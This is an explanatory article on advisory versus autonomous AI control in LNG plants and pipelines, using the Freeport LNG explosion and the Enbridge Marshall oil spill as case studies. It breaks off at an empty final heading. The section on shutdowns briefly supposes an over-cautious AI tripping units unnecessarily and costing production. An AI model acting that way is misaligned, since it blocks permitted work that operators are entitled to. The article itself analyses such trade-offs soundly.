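# Autonomous and human-supervised AI in LNG plants and pipelines

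## How gas plants and pipelines are controlled, and where AI can act

Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is natural gas cooled to about minus 162 °C, which turns it liquid so that ships can carry it. The companies that own or run LNG plants and gas pipelines automated most of the minute-by-minute work long ago and left the rest to people in control rooms. They are now starting to use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to recommend actions to control-room staff, though in a few process plants AI moves valves itself. How much more AI should do depends on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether it can do the task, whether anyone can show that it does so safely enough, and whether the rules permit it.

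### What the plants and pipelines do

Pipeline gas must be cleaned before it is liquefied, because carbon dioxide and water would freeze and plug the cold equipment, and mercury reacts with the aluminium in the heat exchangers. The plant first removes mercury, "acid gas" (carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide), water and the heavier hydrocarbons, according to FERC's *Final Environmental Impact Statement Gulf LNG Liquefaction Project*, a review by the US commission that approves LNG terminals. In Venture Global's *Plaquemines Expansion Project Resource Report 11* (2025), a safety filing for a proposed plant in Louisiana, the company plans for feed gas with up to 2 percent carbon dioxide and allows no more than 50 parts per million after treatment.

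The clean gas then flows through a large heat exchanger, where refrigerants cool it until it condenses. The liquid goes to insulated tanks and from there to ships. Venture Global's *Calcasieu Pass Facility* page lists two 200,000-cubic-metre tanks and two loading berths at another of the company's Louisiana plants. Some of the stored liquid always warms up and evaporates. Plants can compress this boil-off gas and burn it as fuel, as in the Port Arthur expansion that the Department of Energy (2021) reviewed.

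According to Venture Global's figures, the vapour from escaped LNG is at first about 1.4 times as heavy as air, so it flows along the ground. The vapour starts to rise only once it has warmed to about minus 107 °C. If a spark ignites it, it can burn back as a flash fire, and inside a building it can explode.

Pipelines involve less chemistry than gas plants but cover more distance. They can run for hundreds or thousands of miles, with pumps or compressors to move the contents and valves to direct or stop them, as the US regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), explained in the Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety Control Room Management/Human Factors* (2009). PHMSA's *Fact Sheet* on remote control centres, last revised in 2011, describes how pipelines are monitored and controlled. Instruments on the line send readings to a local terminal unit, which relays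 them, typically every 5 or 15 seconds, by telephone line or satellite to a central computer system known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). SCADA displays the readings and raises alarms. Commands to start a pump or close a valve travel back along the same route. The person on duty, day or night, may be very far from the valve in question and often relies on the screen alone, sometimes with a colleague in the field on the telephone.

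### From one valve to the whole plant

The layers of control are easiest to see on a single vessel. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) uses the example of a separator, a tank where a mixed stream from a well settles into gas and liquid. LNG plants contain vessels that work the same way. Gas leaves at the top through a compressor, and liquid at the bottom through a valve. The liquid level has to stay within a band. If it rises too high, liquid gets into the compressor and can wreck it. If it falls too low, gas escapes through the liquid outlet into equipment that may not withstand the pressure.

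At the bottom of the hierarchy are a sensor that measures the level and a valve that changes it. In the first large continuous plants, around 1920, each valve had its own operator, who read the sensor and adjusted the valve. Skogestad (2023) recounts in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* that this soon became impractical and automatic feedback took over.

Suppose a loop has to keep a vessel half full, so its setpoint (the value it has to hold) is 50 percent. The controller compares the measured level with the setpoint and moves the valve in proportion to the difference, by two points of valve opening for each point of level. If the inflow then rises permanently and the valve has to open ten points further to let the extra liquid out, the level will settle at 55 percent, because the valve stays open that far only while the level is five points too high. Operators in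 the 1920s corrected this offset by hand. Manufacturers then added "integral" action, which keeps moving the valve for as long as any error remains, and later a "derivative" term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. The resulting PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller went on sale in 1939 and is still the standard device in the lowest layer of a plant's control system.

Each control loop holds one variable, and the layer above, advanced process control, coordinates several loops when they run into limits. In Skogestad's separator, a pressure controller holds 70 bar by changing the compressor's speed. If so much gas arrives that the compressor reaches full speed, the pressure starts to rise, and at 71 bar a second controller begins to close the feed valve. If the pressure in the well drops to 170 bar, another controller overrides the control-room operator's chosen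 feed rate, since a lower pressure could damage the reservoir. The scheme worked in simulation, but Skogestad warns that the 1 bar gap between the two pressure controllers' setpoints may be too small, in which case both act at once and work against each other. Refineries and petrochemical plants often use model predictive control for this layer instead, which repeatedly forecasts the process with a mathematical model and calculates the best next moves.

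Economic optimisation sits higher still. It looks for the operating point with the lowest cost

J = p_F·F + p_Q·Q − p_P·P

where F is the feed, Q the energy used, P the product, and each p the matching price. For the separator the answer might be a different pressure or a larger feed, which the optimiser passes down as new setpoints. In textbooks, at least. Skogestad notes that most plants have no such layer, and lecture slides from his university, NTNU's *Supervisory control*, describe real-time optimisation as rarely used and manual control as still common. In many plants the optimiser is a person with a spreadsheet and some experience.

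The layers can work separately because they run at different speeds. After a time t, a simple loop has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the way to a new setpoint, where τ is its characteristic response time, so after 4τ it has covered 98.2 percent. Skogestad's rule of thumb is therefore that each layer should be four to ten times slower than the one beneath it. An AI model that needs a minute to produce an answer is too slow to hold a fast-moving level, but it can choose the setpoint. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) accordingly places machine learning in the upper layers, where it can supply setpoints in place of the optimiser or control laws in place of the predictive controller.

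The control-room operator works alongside all of these layers. On the separator, the operator sets the feed rate, adjusts setpoints, can take any loop into manual, and handles whatever the automatic layers cannot. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, points out that every layer assumes the process will stay within its design conditions. An abnormal situation is a departure from those conditions, such as worn equipment, a sticking valve, or a false reading. If the level sensor freezes at 50 percent, for example, the controller registers no error and leaves the valve alone while the vessel fills. A person may notice that more is flowing in than out, conclude that the reading must be wrong, and cut the feed. This kind of work has stayed with people because no single measurement is enough to identify the problem.

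### Alarms, trips and relief valves

If nobody notices, other equipment has to prevent the accident. For example, the separator might have an alarm at 70 percent and a shutdown limit at 85 percent.

The same 2009 Federal Register rule defines an alarm, for US pipelines, as a sound or light indicating that equipment or a process has gone outside safety-related limits that the operating company has set. An alarm does not operate any equipment, so it protects the plant only if somebody notices it, understands it and acts in time.

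The safety instrumented system acts without an operator. It has its own level sensor, logic and valve, all separate from the control system, so the frozen sensor does not affect it. When the level reaches 85 percent, it closes the inlet, which engineers call a trip. The same kind of system can also cut off the feed gas to a whole area, seal off the equipment in sections and release the pressure from it.

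A relief valve is even simpler. Typically a spring holds it shut until the pressure inside the vessel overcomes it. If the gas outlet were blocked and the pressure climbed, the valve would open and let gas out to a flare, where it burns. It would not respond to the rising liquid itself.

Venture Global describes all three for its Louisiana plant and treats them as independent layers of protection, each of which should work regardless of what the others do. Control-room operators will be able to step in during an upset, but the company says the plant will shut down safely if they do not. This is a promise in a permit application, not a record of performance. If it holds, nobody has to be in the control room for the plant to shut down. The operator's job would then be to find the cause of a problem and keep the plant running in the time between the alarm and the trip, and to handle situations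 for which no designer provided a trip.

### Four degrees of AI control

AI could act at several points in this process. Suppose the well starts to deliver more liquid than usual and the separator's level keeps drifting upward.

Advisory AI recommends an action that the control-room operator must carry out or approve before anything in the plant changes. It might forecast that the level will reach the alarm in twenty minutes and suggest cutting the feed by 3 percent. The risks are that the operator follows bad advice or ignores good advice.

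Closed-loop AI changes setpoints or valves without a person approving each change. If the AI may change only setpoints, the ordinary level controller stays in place beneath it, and an engineer can restrict the setpoint to a range, such as 40 to 60 percent, to limit the harm a bad setpoint can do. Alhazmi designed an AI layer on this principle and tested it on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant widely used as a benchmark in control research. The AI can request a new setpoint within fixed limits, and a separate program checks the request before it takes effect, but the AI cannot move a valve directly. An AI that does move the valve replaces the level controller, so it has to respond as quickly as the process requires, and no conventional loop beneath it will correct a mistake. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* reports that AI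 directly controlled a distillation column in Japan for 35 days.

Supervised autonomy is closed-loop AI that a person monitors and can switch off. The supervision only works if that person notices the AI going wrong in time to take over and still remembers how to run the unit by hand.

Full autonomy means that no person is expected to watch or step in, even in an abnormal situation. The AI itself would have to work out that the level sensor has frozen. With nobody in the control room, the alarm also no longer protects anything unless the AI responds to it, so that layer of protection is either lost or becomes part of the system it was meant to back up.

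*The autonomous industrial plant* (2020) and *Autonomous systems*, by ABB, which sells control systems, both set out finer scales, with six levels for process plants. In my reading of the evidence, the most important boundary is simpler than these six levels.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes systems that need human approval before they act from systems that act unless a human intervenes. An inattentive operator delays the first kind but does not stop the second from acting.

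A plant can use different degrees of autonomy for different tasks. Sharma and Pursiainen expect several forms of oversight to run side by side, and ARC Advisory Group, a consultancy, expects different units of one plant to be at different stages. AI might hold the separator's level under supervision and advise on the feed rate, while people still start the unit up by hand. LNG Industry's *Towards the Autonomous LNG Plant* describes many LNG plants as heavily reliant on manual work during startups, changes of feed gas and ship loading. The article promotes Honeywell's automation products and may overstate this reliance, but its examples are plausible because conditions change most during these tasks. A claim that a plant "runs autonomously" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it covers.

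### What the dispute is about

Automatic controls in a gas plant already act constantly without a human approving each action. The level controller moves its valve, the pressure override cuts the feed below the operator's setting, and the safety instrumented system can shut down the plant. An objection to AI based solely on the lack of human approval for each action would also apply to PID controllers.

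The better objection is that engineers write the rule a conventional controller follows, whereas a machine-learning system derives its behaviour from data. Skogestad says an important advantage of the conventional controller's fixed links is that the engineer can directly specify the response to a given situation. A machine-learning system's actions may be hard to explain, and it can become less accurate when the process moves away from the conditions in the data it learned from. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cyber-security agencies, make this distinction in their joint guidance on AI in operational technology (the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment). They count traditional control logic as a form of AI, but focus the guidance on machine learning, language models and AI agents because these raise more complex safety and security problems.

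Skogestad concedes that conventional schemes that switch between controllers still pose unsolved theoretical problems, and that some can chatter back and forth or even behave chaotically. Plants use them anyway, based on simulation and long experience. Requiring complete mathematical proof would therefore rule out some of the automation that plants already rely on.

Discretion is the other source of trouble. Engineers can fully specify in advance how to hold a level at 50 percent, but not how to decide whether to believe a sensor, or whether to cut production now or wait ten minutes. Those decisions require a diagnosis from incomplete and sometimes contradictory evidence, and it is hard to write a test that covers every case. An AI that manages abnormal situations therefore needs a great deal of discretion, while one that adjusts a single setpoint within a narrow range needs little, however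 complicated its inner workings.

### Why shutting down is not a free fallback

An AI could run a gas plant and stop it whenever the AI is unsure, but stopping a plant is costly. Alhazmi observes that driverless metro trains work in roughly this way, coming to a safe halt if something goes wrong.

One consequence of a trip is lost production. Venture Global's proposed plant would make an average of 27.5 million tonnes of LNG a year, or about 75,000 tonnes a day, and a trip that stops a single unit would halt only part of that output. The company designs its liquefaction systems to be available at least 93 percent of the time, which leaves about 25 days a year for all stoppages, including maintenance. An over-cautious AI could quickly use up those days by tripping units unnecessarily.

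Restarting a plant after a shutdown is also dangerous. Flows, temperatures and pressures all change at once, and the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2017) warned plants restarting after Hurricane Harvey that many automatic systems run under manual control during startup. *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), also cites time pressure, tired staff, valves left in the wrong position, and crews who have seldom practised the procedure because their plant rarely stops.

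How much more dangerous startup is than normal operation remains uncertain. CSB's *Safety Digest* repeats an industry estimate that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup. The estimate comes from a 1995 guideline, which cites a 1992 survey of large losses. The digest also cites a 2010 finding that half of refinery incidents happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. AIChE found a much lower share. Of 38 major incidents that the CSB had investigated since 1998, three (about 8 percent) occurred during the startup of continuous equipment. Those three killed 22 people. These figures measure different things, and none is specific to LNG. But continuous plants spend so little time starting up that even 8 percent is probably disproportionate.

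In one case in the digest, a vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia in 2008, killing two people, while staff were restarting a unit after a long outage. The company had installed a new control system during the outage but, the CSB found, had not adequately trained the operators to use it. In another case, at First Chemical in Mississippi in 2002, a distillation column exploded after being shut down for five weeks with 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical still inside. Steam had leaked through closed valves and heated the chemical.

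A trip is still the right response when the alternative is a burst vessel, and these figures are no reason to override one. But they do mean that an AI cannot make a plant safe simply by stopping it often. Alhazmi counts even an orderly shutdown as a failure in his tests, on a par with a trip. That is a sensible way to measure whether an AI can keep a plant running, but it gives no credit for recognising when the plant should stop.

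## The Freeport LNG explosion of 2022

On 8 June 2022 a pipe burst at Freeport LNG, an export plant on Quintana Island in Texas, and the escaping gas exploded. LNG had been warming inside the pipe for five days. Instruments recorded the rise in temperature, and people on site saw piping move and heard it bang, but nobody worked out the cause. AI plays no part in the official account, but the accident is a useful test for arguments about AI because the evidence was split between the control system and the people on site.

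The most detailed account is IFO Group's *June 8, 2022* (2022), the root cause report by consultants Freeport hired under an agreement with PHMSA. According to PHMSA's *Freeport LNG RCFA* page, Freeport redacted the public version when it asked the agency to keep the report confidential. Much of the text is blacked out, including valve numbers and often the words for what an operator did to a valve. Some of the valve movements described here are therefore inferences from the surrounding text, FERC's summary and Freeport's statements.

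### A relief valve shut off after a test

The pipe carried LNG near the storage tanks. It consisted of an 18-inch inner pipe inside a 24-inch outer one, with a vacuum between them for insulation. If operators closed the valves at both ends, only one relief valve protected the pipe from excess pressure. It was set to open at 225 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), or about 15.5 bar.

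Relief valves need regular testing. For each test, a worker closes a hand-operated valve at the inlet to isolate the relief valve from the pipe, and must reopen it afterwards. On 26 April 2022 a contractor tested this relief valve with the help of a Freeport operator, who was working overtime on a scheduled day off and initialled the test as a pass. Only Freeport's own operators were allowed to move the inlet valve, but the company had no written procedure for the job.

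IFO Group concluded that this operator most probably forgot to reopen the inlet valve, though no sensor or witness confirmed it. The investigators inspected the valve three days after the explosion, then reviewed the work orders and permits since April and found no other job that would have required anyone to touch it.

Temperature records from the previous year support them. Between 21 October and 26 December 2021 the relief valve repeatedly let LNG out of the same line to keep the pressure below 225 psig, so its inlet must have been open then. A laboratory tested the valve after the accident and found that it released at 212 to 215 psig, so it would have protected the pipe in June if the pressure had reached it.

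During the 2021 episode, the line's last safeguard was also in routine use for two months. Someone could have asked then why LNG was getting trapped in the line.

### Five days of warming

At 8:21 a.m. on 3 June a control-room operator closed one valve on the line, and the temperature began to rise immediately. At 4:44 p.m. an operator closed a second valve, which sealed LNG inside the pipe. IFO Group interviewed the operators but could not establish why either valve was closed.

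Vacuum insulation slows the flow of heat into a pipe but does not stop it. In normal operation, fresh cold LNG carries that heat away. When the LNG stops flowing, it warms and some of it boils. LNG takes up roughly 600 times more room as a gas, and the vapour cannot escape from a sealed pipe, so the pressure rises until it prevents further boiling at that temperature. This "vapour pressure" climbs steeply as the liquid gets warmer. At the critical point, which IFO Group put at −107.3 °F (−77 °C) and 717.1 psig (49 bar) for Freeport's LNG, liquid and vapour become indistinguishable and boiling ends. The pressure keeps climbing beyond that point because the same mass of fluid is still getting hotter in the same space.

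The line had no pressure gauge, so the investigators calculated the pressure from the temperature readings. They first subtracted 20 °F, because Freeport believed that the thermometers on the pipe wall read that much warmer than the LNG. Up to the critical point they used the vapour pressure at each temperature. Beyond it they looked for a final state that satisfied two equations:

ΔH = Q

S_final = S_initial + (Q / T_final) · MW

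Here Q is the heat that entered each pound of fluid, H is the fluid's enthalpy (its internal energy plus pressure times volume), S is its entropy, T is the absolute temperature, and the molecular weight MW converts pounds to moles. The calculated pressure was 1,313 psig (about 91 bar), nearly six times the relief valve's setting.

That figure is approximate. In a rigid sealed pipe, the heat equals the rise in internal energy, which is smaller than the rise in enthalpy while the pressure is climbing. The investigators also used the hottest reading along the pipe, to obtain a maximum. The diagnosis does not depend on the exact number, because the pressure was already more than three times the relief setting at the critical point, three hours before the rupture.

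Rain held the temperature steady for about 14 hours from the evening of 3 June, after which the temperature rose for four days. The adjoining pipe, which runs up the side of a tank, warmed faster. It was built for liquid at −162 °C, but by late on 6 June its top was above 70 °F (21 °C).

On the morning of 6 June an operator working outside emailed a supervisor that this adjoining pipe had visibly moved. It had fallen off its supports and damaged a spring-loaded one. The engineer who inspected it the next day specialised in pumps and compressors and had little experience with piping. He blamed a missing support and a failed spring, and noted that the pipe was "shaking slowly and slightly". He did not know that LNG was trapped and warming next to it. Senior engineers and managers received his report, but none of them went to look at the pipe.

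At 4:43 a.m. on 8 June the flexible expansion joints in the inner pipe began to break. LNG leaked into the vacuum space and, as it expanded, cooled the pipe for 17 minutes. With the insulation gone, the pipe then warmed faster than before and passed the critical temperature at about 8:25 a.m. Contractors nearby heard "banging" and other strange noises and told the control room. It sent an operator, who saw nothing abnormal. The pipe burst at 11:28 a.m.

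### The explosion and fires

Witnesses mistook the noise of the rupture for thunder. IFO Group classified the rupture as a boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion, or BLEVE, in which a vessel holding liquid far above its normal boiling point breaks open, the pressure drops suddenly, and much of the liquid turns to gas almost at once.

About 10,570 pounds (4.8 tonnes) of methane escaped in the roughly nine seconds before damaged electrical wiring ignited it. The gas was already warm enough to rise quickly, and the investigators estimated that no more than half of it burned in the visible fireball. The vapour cloud explosion was weak because the gas was in the open and there was little of it. The initial pipe burst did most of the structural damage, breaking a concrete deck and throwing lengths of pipe into steelwork and other lines.

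LNG drained into a trench and burned for about 45 minutes, along with cable and pipe insulation. One flying section of pipe broke a smaller LNG line, which leaked until 5:25 p.m. FERC attributes the pool fire to this smaller line, but IFO Group, whose account is more detailed, reports that the leak never ignited.

FERC recorded no injuries or deaths, and no damage outside the fence. The nearest control building, 385 feet away, had no structural damage. The lack of casualties was partly luck, since contractors had been working close to the pipe that morning.

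### What the investigators blamed

In *Freeport LNG Incident Review*, PHMSA's regional director, Bryan Lethcoe, listed the root and contributing causes without redactions. One root cause was the handling of relief valves. Freeport had no written procedure for testing them, and operators learned the job by watching a colleague. It also had no formal programme for car seals, which are tags or cables that hold a valve in its correct position and must be broken before anyone can move it. Nobody kept a list of the seals or had to check them. Checking them during the six weeks after the test could have revealed the closed inlet valve.

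Another root cause was the lack of any warning that the pipe was getting warmer. The thermometers on the inner pipe were meant for cool-down, when staff gradually chill an empty line so that its top and bottom contract evenly. Freeport had not adapted their alarms for normal operation. The control system logged each alarm without a sound or a light, and the readings appeared faintly on the screen, with no label to show which pipe they came from. Fourteen thermometers on the outer pipe were supposed to detect leaks, but only three worked. Those three showed nothing unusual until just before the rupture, so repairing the others might not have helped.

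The remaining root cause was a set of procedures that let operators trap LNG between two closed valves. A laminated sheet, kept in a drawer at the control desk, listed the valve positions for each mode of operation and marked some valves "Operator Choice". Control-room operators gave IFO Group inconsistent answers about whether this meant any position was safe. A 2016 hazard study had not considered what would happen if both valves were shut. Freeport later changed the design to vacuum-insulated pipe, with no record of a new review, and changed the valve procedures without following its own approval process. IFO Group counted these omissions as contributing causes, along with the failure to understand why the pipe had moved.

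Fatigue was the other contributing cause. Shifts averaged more than 12 hours, and in the first half of 2022 operators worked overtime on a scheduled day off more than 900 times. According to IFO Group, 23 percent of staff worked 110 to 119 percent of their scheduled hours, 54 percent worked over 120 percent, and 20 percent worked over 130 percent. Soraghan, Lee and Anchondo (2022) reported in *Fatigue contributed to Texas LNG explosion, probe says* that nearly three-quarters had exceeded their schedules by at least 20 percent, evidently by adding the last two groups together. But as IFO Group words it, "over 120 percent" should already include everyone over 130, which would make the share 54 percent.

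Either figure indicates overworked staff, but that doesn't prove the operator at the April test was too tired to remember a valve, and IFO Group called fatigue only a probable factor. Its decision to rule out training as a contributing cause is less convincing. It found that training needed significant improvement but excluded it because Freeport had few procedures to train from and kept inconsistent records, which look more like reasons to include it.

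### Eight months without exports

The blast caused about $275 million in damage, according to Reuters' *Freeport LNG Settles with US EPA Over Safety Failures for June* (2023). Houston Public Media's *TCEQ fines Freeport LNG for alleged air pollution, record keeping violations* (2026) reports that the plant stayed shut for eight months. At its full capacity of 15 million tonnes a year, the plant would have produced about 10 million tonnes of LNG in that time.

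Estimates of Freeport's share of the US LNG industry differ. Weber (2022), writing for S&P Global, put it at about 15 percent of the country's LNG supply. LNG Prime's *PHMSA* article gives 17 percent of export capacity, or about 2 billion cubic feet a day, and Soraghan and colleagues gave a figure of nearly 20 percent. Hart Energy reported that the explosion made global LNG prices spike. Russia was cutting gas supplies to Europe at the time and other plants were also down, so it is hard to say how much of the rise the explosion caused.

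Freeport at first hoped to restart partially within about 90 days. On 30 June, PHMSA proposed a safety order that would require Freeport to get the agency's written approval before returning to normal operation, and the two agreed on the terms in August. Freeport had to commission the root cause report, assess the damage and draw up repair plans. It also had to submit evaluations of its operating and control-system procedures and of its staff's qualifications and training. FERC separately required written authorisation before any non-emergency operation, and Freeport made more than 100 filings with the commission by the end of 2022. FERC then approved the restart in stages between 26 January and 8 March 2023, beginning with transfer piping and the system that handles boil-off gas.

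Freeport settled with the US Environmental Protection Agency for $163,054, less than a tenth of one percent of the damage. Texas regulators later fined the company $103,240 for air pollution and record-keeping violations, some connected with the explosion and some dating back to 2019. Freeport denied those allegations. The lost output surely gave the company a much stronger financial reason to avoid another accident than the fines did.

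In *Pipeline Safety* (2026), a proposal published in November, PHMSA acknowledges that its federal LNG safety regulations still rest largely on a 2001 industry standard and that it has not updated them since 2006. It proposes to adopt the standard's 2026 edition. A newer standard might have helped at Freeport, but the plant did not follow its own process for approving changes and might not have followed a better rule either.

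### Whether AI could have prevented it

IFO Group did not examine whether AI would have helped, so any answer is an inference from the facts it collected.

The pipe began to warm 123 hours before it burst, and the temperature readings were in the control system throughout. A program that compared them with the valve positions could have raised an alarm on the first day. This would not have needed machine learning, because an engineer can write a rule in an afternoon that triggers an alarm when both valves are shut and the temperature is rising. Soraghan and colleagues report that Freeport has since added control-room alerts for valve positions and temperatures that indicate trapped LNG.

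AI might have helped more with the diagnosis. The outside operator's email, the engineer's report and the temperature log all concerned connected pipes, but the engineer did not have the temperatures when he blamed the supports. A language model with access to all three could have flagged that the pipe that had moved was joined to one that had been warming since 3 June. This is plausible but speculative, and it assumes Freeport would have connected the model to its email and maintenance records as well as the control system.

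A system that learned what was normal from past data could also have made things worse. In late 2021, the relief valve on the same line repeatedly released LNG over two months. If those months were in the training data, the software might have classed a warm, pressurised line as normal. To raise an alarm in June, it would have had to detect how conditions differed from those of the previous autumn.

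The closed inlet valve is harder for software to detect. Between 26 April and 3 June, the temperature data would not have revealed it, because the line was not under excess pressure and the relief valve would have stayed shut anyway. A program could have detected it then only if a sensor reported the position of the hand-operated valve. After 3 June, a program could have detected the problem indirectly by estimating pressure from temperature, as the investigators did later. The estimate would have passed 225 psig and kept rising, which should not happen if a relief valve is working. The estimated pressure had reached 716 psig by 8:25 a.m. on 8 June, so even the latest possible warning would have come three hours before the rupture.

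Someone would still have had to act on the warning. Operators told IFO Group that the control room had too many alarms, some of them for equipment that had been out of service for years, and they could easily have ignored advice from an AI as they ignored some of those alarms. Managers might have ignored it too. According to Soraghan and colleagues, IFO investigators told county officials that managers had kept the plant running out of "hubris", because they did not want to acknowledge a problem. The remark is second-hand, but it suggests that better predictions would not stop people from ignoring an advisory AI.

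Closed-loop AI could have acted without the operators. On 3 June, it might have reopened a valve and let the LNG flow to a tank, at almost no cost compared with eight months of lost production. By the morning of 8 June, reopening the valve would have released hot, high-pressure gas into cold piping, which might not have been safe. An AI with authority over these valves would have needed either to act early or to detect when opening a valve could be dangerous and leave it closed.

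The same AI could also have caused the accident. Freeport's procedures let the operator choose the valve positions, and its hazard study had never identified the danger of closing both valves. An AI working from those documents would have had no instruction against doing so. Engineers who recognised the hazard could have added one, but they could equally have programmed the conventional control system to block the second valve from closing.

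The incident reflects poorly on human control, because people closed both valves for reasons nobody could later explain, and someone probably left the relief valve isolated. But people also noticed signs that the control system did not detect. An operator saw the pipe off its supports, and contractors heard it banging hours before it burst. A plant with fewer people outside would have needed cameras or microphones to pick up the same signs.

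Automating the control room would not have prevented the April mistake either, because it happened out in the plant, at a valve that someone had to turn by hand. The mistake was so dangerous because the pipe had only one layer of protection. A second relief valve with its own inlet, or a pressure sensor connected to a safety instrumented system that could reopen the line, would have provided a second layer of protection whether a person or an AI was in charge. Safety engineers can calculate how many such layers a hazard requires, but only for hazards that someone has identified.

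## The Marshall pipeline spill and US control-room rules

At Freeport, nobody worked out what the temperature readings meant. Twelve years earlier, the control-room staff for Enbridge's Line 6B pipeline in Michigan discussed their alarms over three shifts and settled on the wrong explanation. Line 6B carried crude oil, but its staff used the same kind of SCADA system as gas-pipeline staff, and US rules now place similar duties on both.

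The main account of the Marshall spill is *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents.

### Seventeen hours

Enbridge, a Canadian company, ran the line from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. It had planned a ten-hour shutdown starting on the evening of 25 July 2010. The operator began switching off pumps at 5:55 p.m. Michigan time. At 5:58 the 30-inch pipe split open along nearly seven feet, in a wetland near Marshall. The pressure was 486 psig, below the 523 psig limit then in force, but cracks had been growing in the corroded steel for years. An inspection in 2005 had detected the crack that failed, and Enbridge had not repaired it.

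The pump station just upstream shut itself down at once. Three alarms appeared on the operator's screen almost together, two for abnormal pressure and one for the station's shutdown. By 6:03 seven more pressure alarms had followed, along with one from the Material Balance System (MBS), Enbridge's leak-detection software. The MBS calculated how much oil should be flowing through each section and compared that with the flow meter readings. It labelled its alarms "5-minute", "20-minute" or "2-hour", and this one was "5-minute", the label for the largest leaks.

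Enbridge employed analysts to interpret the MBS. At 6:05 the analyst on duty told the operator that the leak alarm was caused by column separation, a pocket of vapour that forms where the pressure is too low to keep the oil liquid. Like a rupture, column separation shows up as low pressure and missing volume, but the remedy is to pump in more oil. The alarm then cleared by itself because the oil had stopped moving, and the operator stopped worrying about it.

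The night shift took over between 8:00 and 8:30 p.m. Enbridge did not require a written handover, and the new operator later said nobody had told him about the alarms. At 9:25 a resident called emergency services about a very strong smell of natural gas or crude oil. Firefighters searched with gas detectors, which would probably have registered the oil only at close range, and left without finding the source. Seven more people called over the next 14 hours. The dispatchers told them the fire department had already investigated the smell, and did not contact Enbridge.

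At 4:04 a.m. the night operator restarted the line on schedule. A leak alarm appeared within eight minutes, and another analyst again blamed column separation. At 4:24 the pressure beyond Marshall was still below 1 psig. Enbridge's procedures required staff to stop the line if they could not restore the column within ten minutes. The shift lead instead used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the pipe, and estimated that filling it would take 20 minutes. The operator told a colleague at the receiving terminal in Sarnia, Ontario, that either the line had drained during the stop "or else I'm leaking".

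He was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour. After roughly an hour the terminal had received 71,062 gallons, so the missing share was about

(396,000 − 71,062) / 396,000 ≈ 82 percent

Another Enbridge procedure required staff to treat any difference above 10 percent as a confirmed leak. They stopped the pumps at 5:03 but did not follow the procedure.

At 6:35 a shift lead called the on-call supervisor, with the analyst on the line. The analyst called the alarms "false" because the MBS was unreliable whenever a line contained column separation. This reasoning was circular, because a rupture would also have produced the signs of column separation, which were low pressure and missing oil. The supervisor told them to try again. The Sarnia operator later told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak that morning and that the analyst had dismissed it. The second attempt ran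 from 7:20 to 7:52, and the pressure never rose above 4 psig. Near the end of his shift, the night operator said that something about the situation felt wrong.

The day-shift operator reviewed the previous evening's data, noticed the sudden pressure drop at Marshall and told his shift lead. At 10:16 another shift lead asked Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager didn't think so, partly because nobody had phoned to report a spill, and said he was fine with them starting the line a third time. At 11:17 a gas-utility worker phoned to say that oil was running into a creek. The control room closed the valves on either side of the break a minute later.

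### What the restarts cost

About 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres) of oil escaped. The NTSB calculated that 683,436 gallons of it, or 81 percent, entered the broken pipe during the two restarts. Without the restarts, the spill would have been closer to 160,000 gallons.

The clean-up had cost about $767 million by the end of October 2011 and was still continuing when the NTSB reported in July 2012. The Associated Press described the spill as probably the most expensive onshore oil spill in US history. PHMSA proposed a fine of $3.7 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB*. The fine was a record, but it was less than half a percent of the clean-up cost. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms such as headaches and nausea.

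The staff argued about which explanation was likelier, but the two possible mistakes had very unequal costs. Enbridge put its lost revenue from the accident at $13.2 million, and the line stayed shut until September, so each idle day cost at most about $360,000. Suppose the restarts were responsible for half of the clean-up bill, or about $384 million. Waiting a day for someone to walk the line was then worthwhile if the probability of a rupture was above

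p = 0.36 / 384 ≈ 0.1 percent

This estimate is rough, and the half share is an assumption. But even if the staff had been 99 percent sure of column separation, they should have sent someone to look. An AI that reported only the most likely cause of an alarm could have led them to the same mistake. It would also have needed to report how likely the worst cause was.

### Why everyone believed the analyst

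Formally, the operator could stop the line without fear of repercussions, and the analyst's job was to judge whether the MBS was working properly. But the NTSB concluded that the analyst in effect became the team's leader. He supplied both a cause and a remedy, and the operator, shift leads and supervisor accepted them without looking for another explanation. At least two of the staff on duty had no training in the MBS displays, so they would have struggled to check his reasoning.

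From experience, they also expected a harmless cause. Analysts handled an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls per shift in 2010, and the night analyst estimated that three in five were due to column separation. But staff had attributed only three MBS alarms on Line 6B to column separation, none of them near Marshall, where the ground is fairly flat and vapour pockets are less likely. The operators did not check the alarm history or the elevation profile before accepting column separation as the explanation.

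Enbridge had made the same mistake in 1991, when its staff blamed column separation and faulty instruments for the signs of a rupture in Minnesota and kept pumping for more than an hour. The pipeline spilled 1.7 million gallons, and Enbridge introduced the ten-minute limit in response. One operator told investigators that by 2010 staff had become used to exceeding the limit.

Advisory AI would have much the same role as the analyst, interpreting data that the operator cannot easily interpret alone. It could have checked the terrain and the alarm history in seconds, but if it had learned from Enbridge's past alarms, it might also have expected column separation. The company's written procedures would not have settled the question either. Three or more signs of a leak required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls, but under a separate procedure, staff had to treat too little remaining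 pressure in a stopped line as column separation.

A simpler device, an interlock without machine learning, would have prevented most of the spill. After three signs of a leak, it could have blocked the pumps from restarting until someone had inspected the line. Managers would have had to stop staff from bypassing it, as staff had bypassed the ten-minute limit.

### A rule older than the spill

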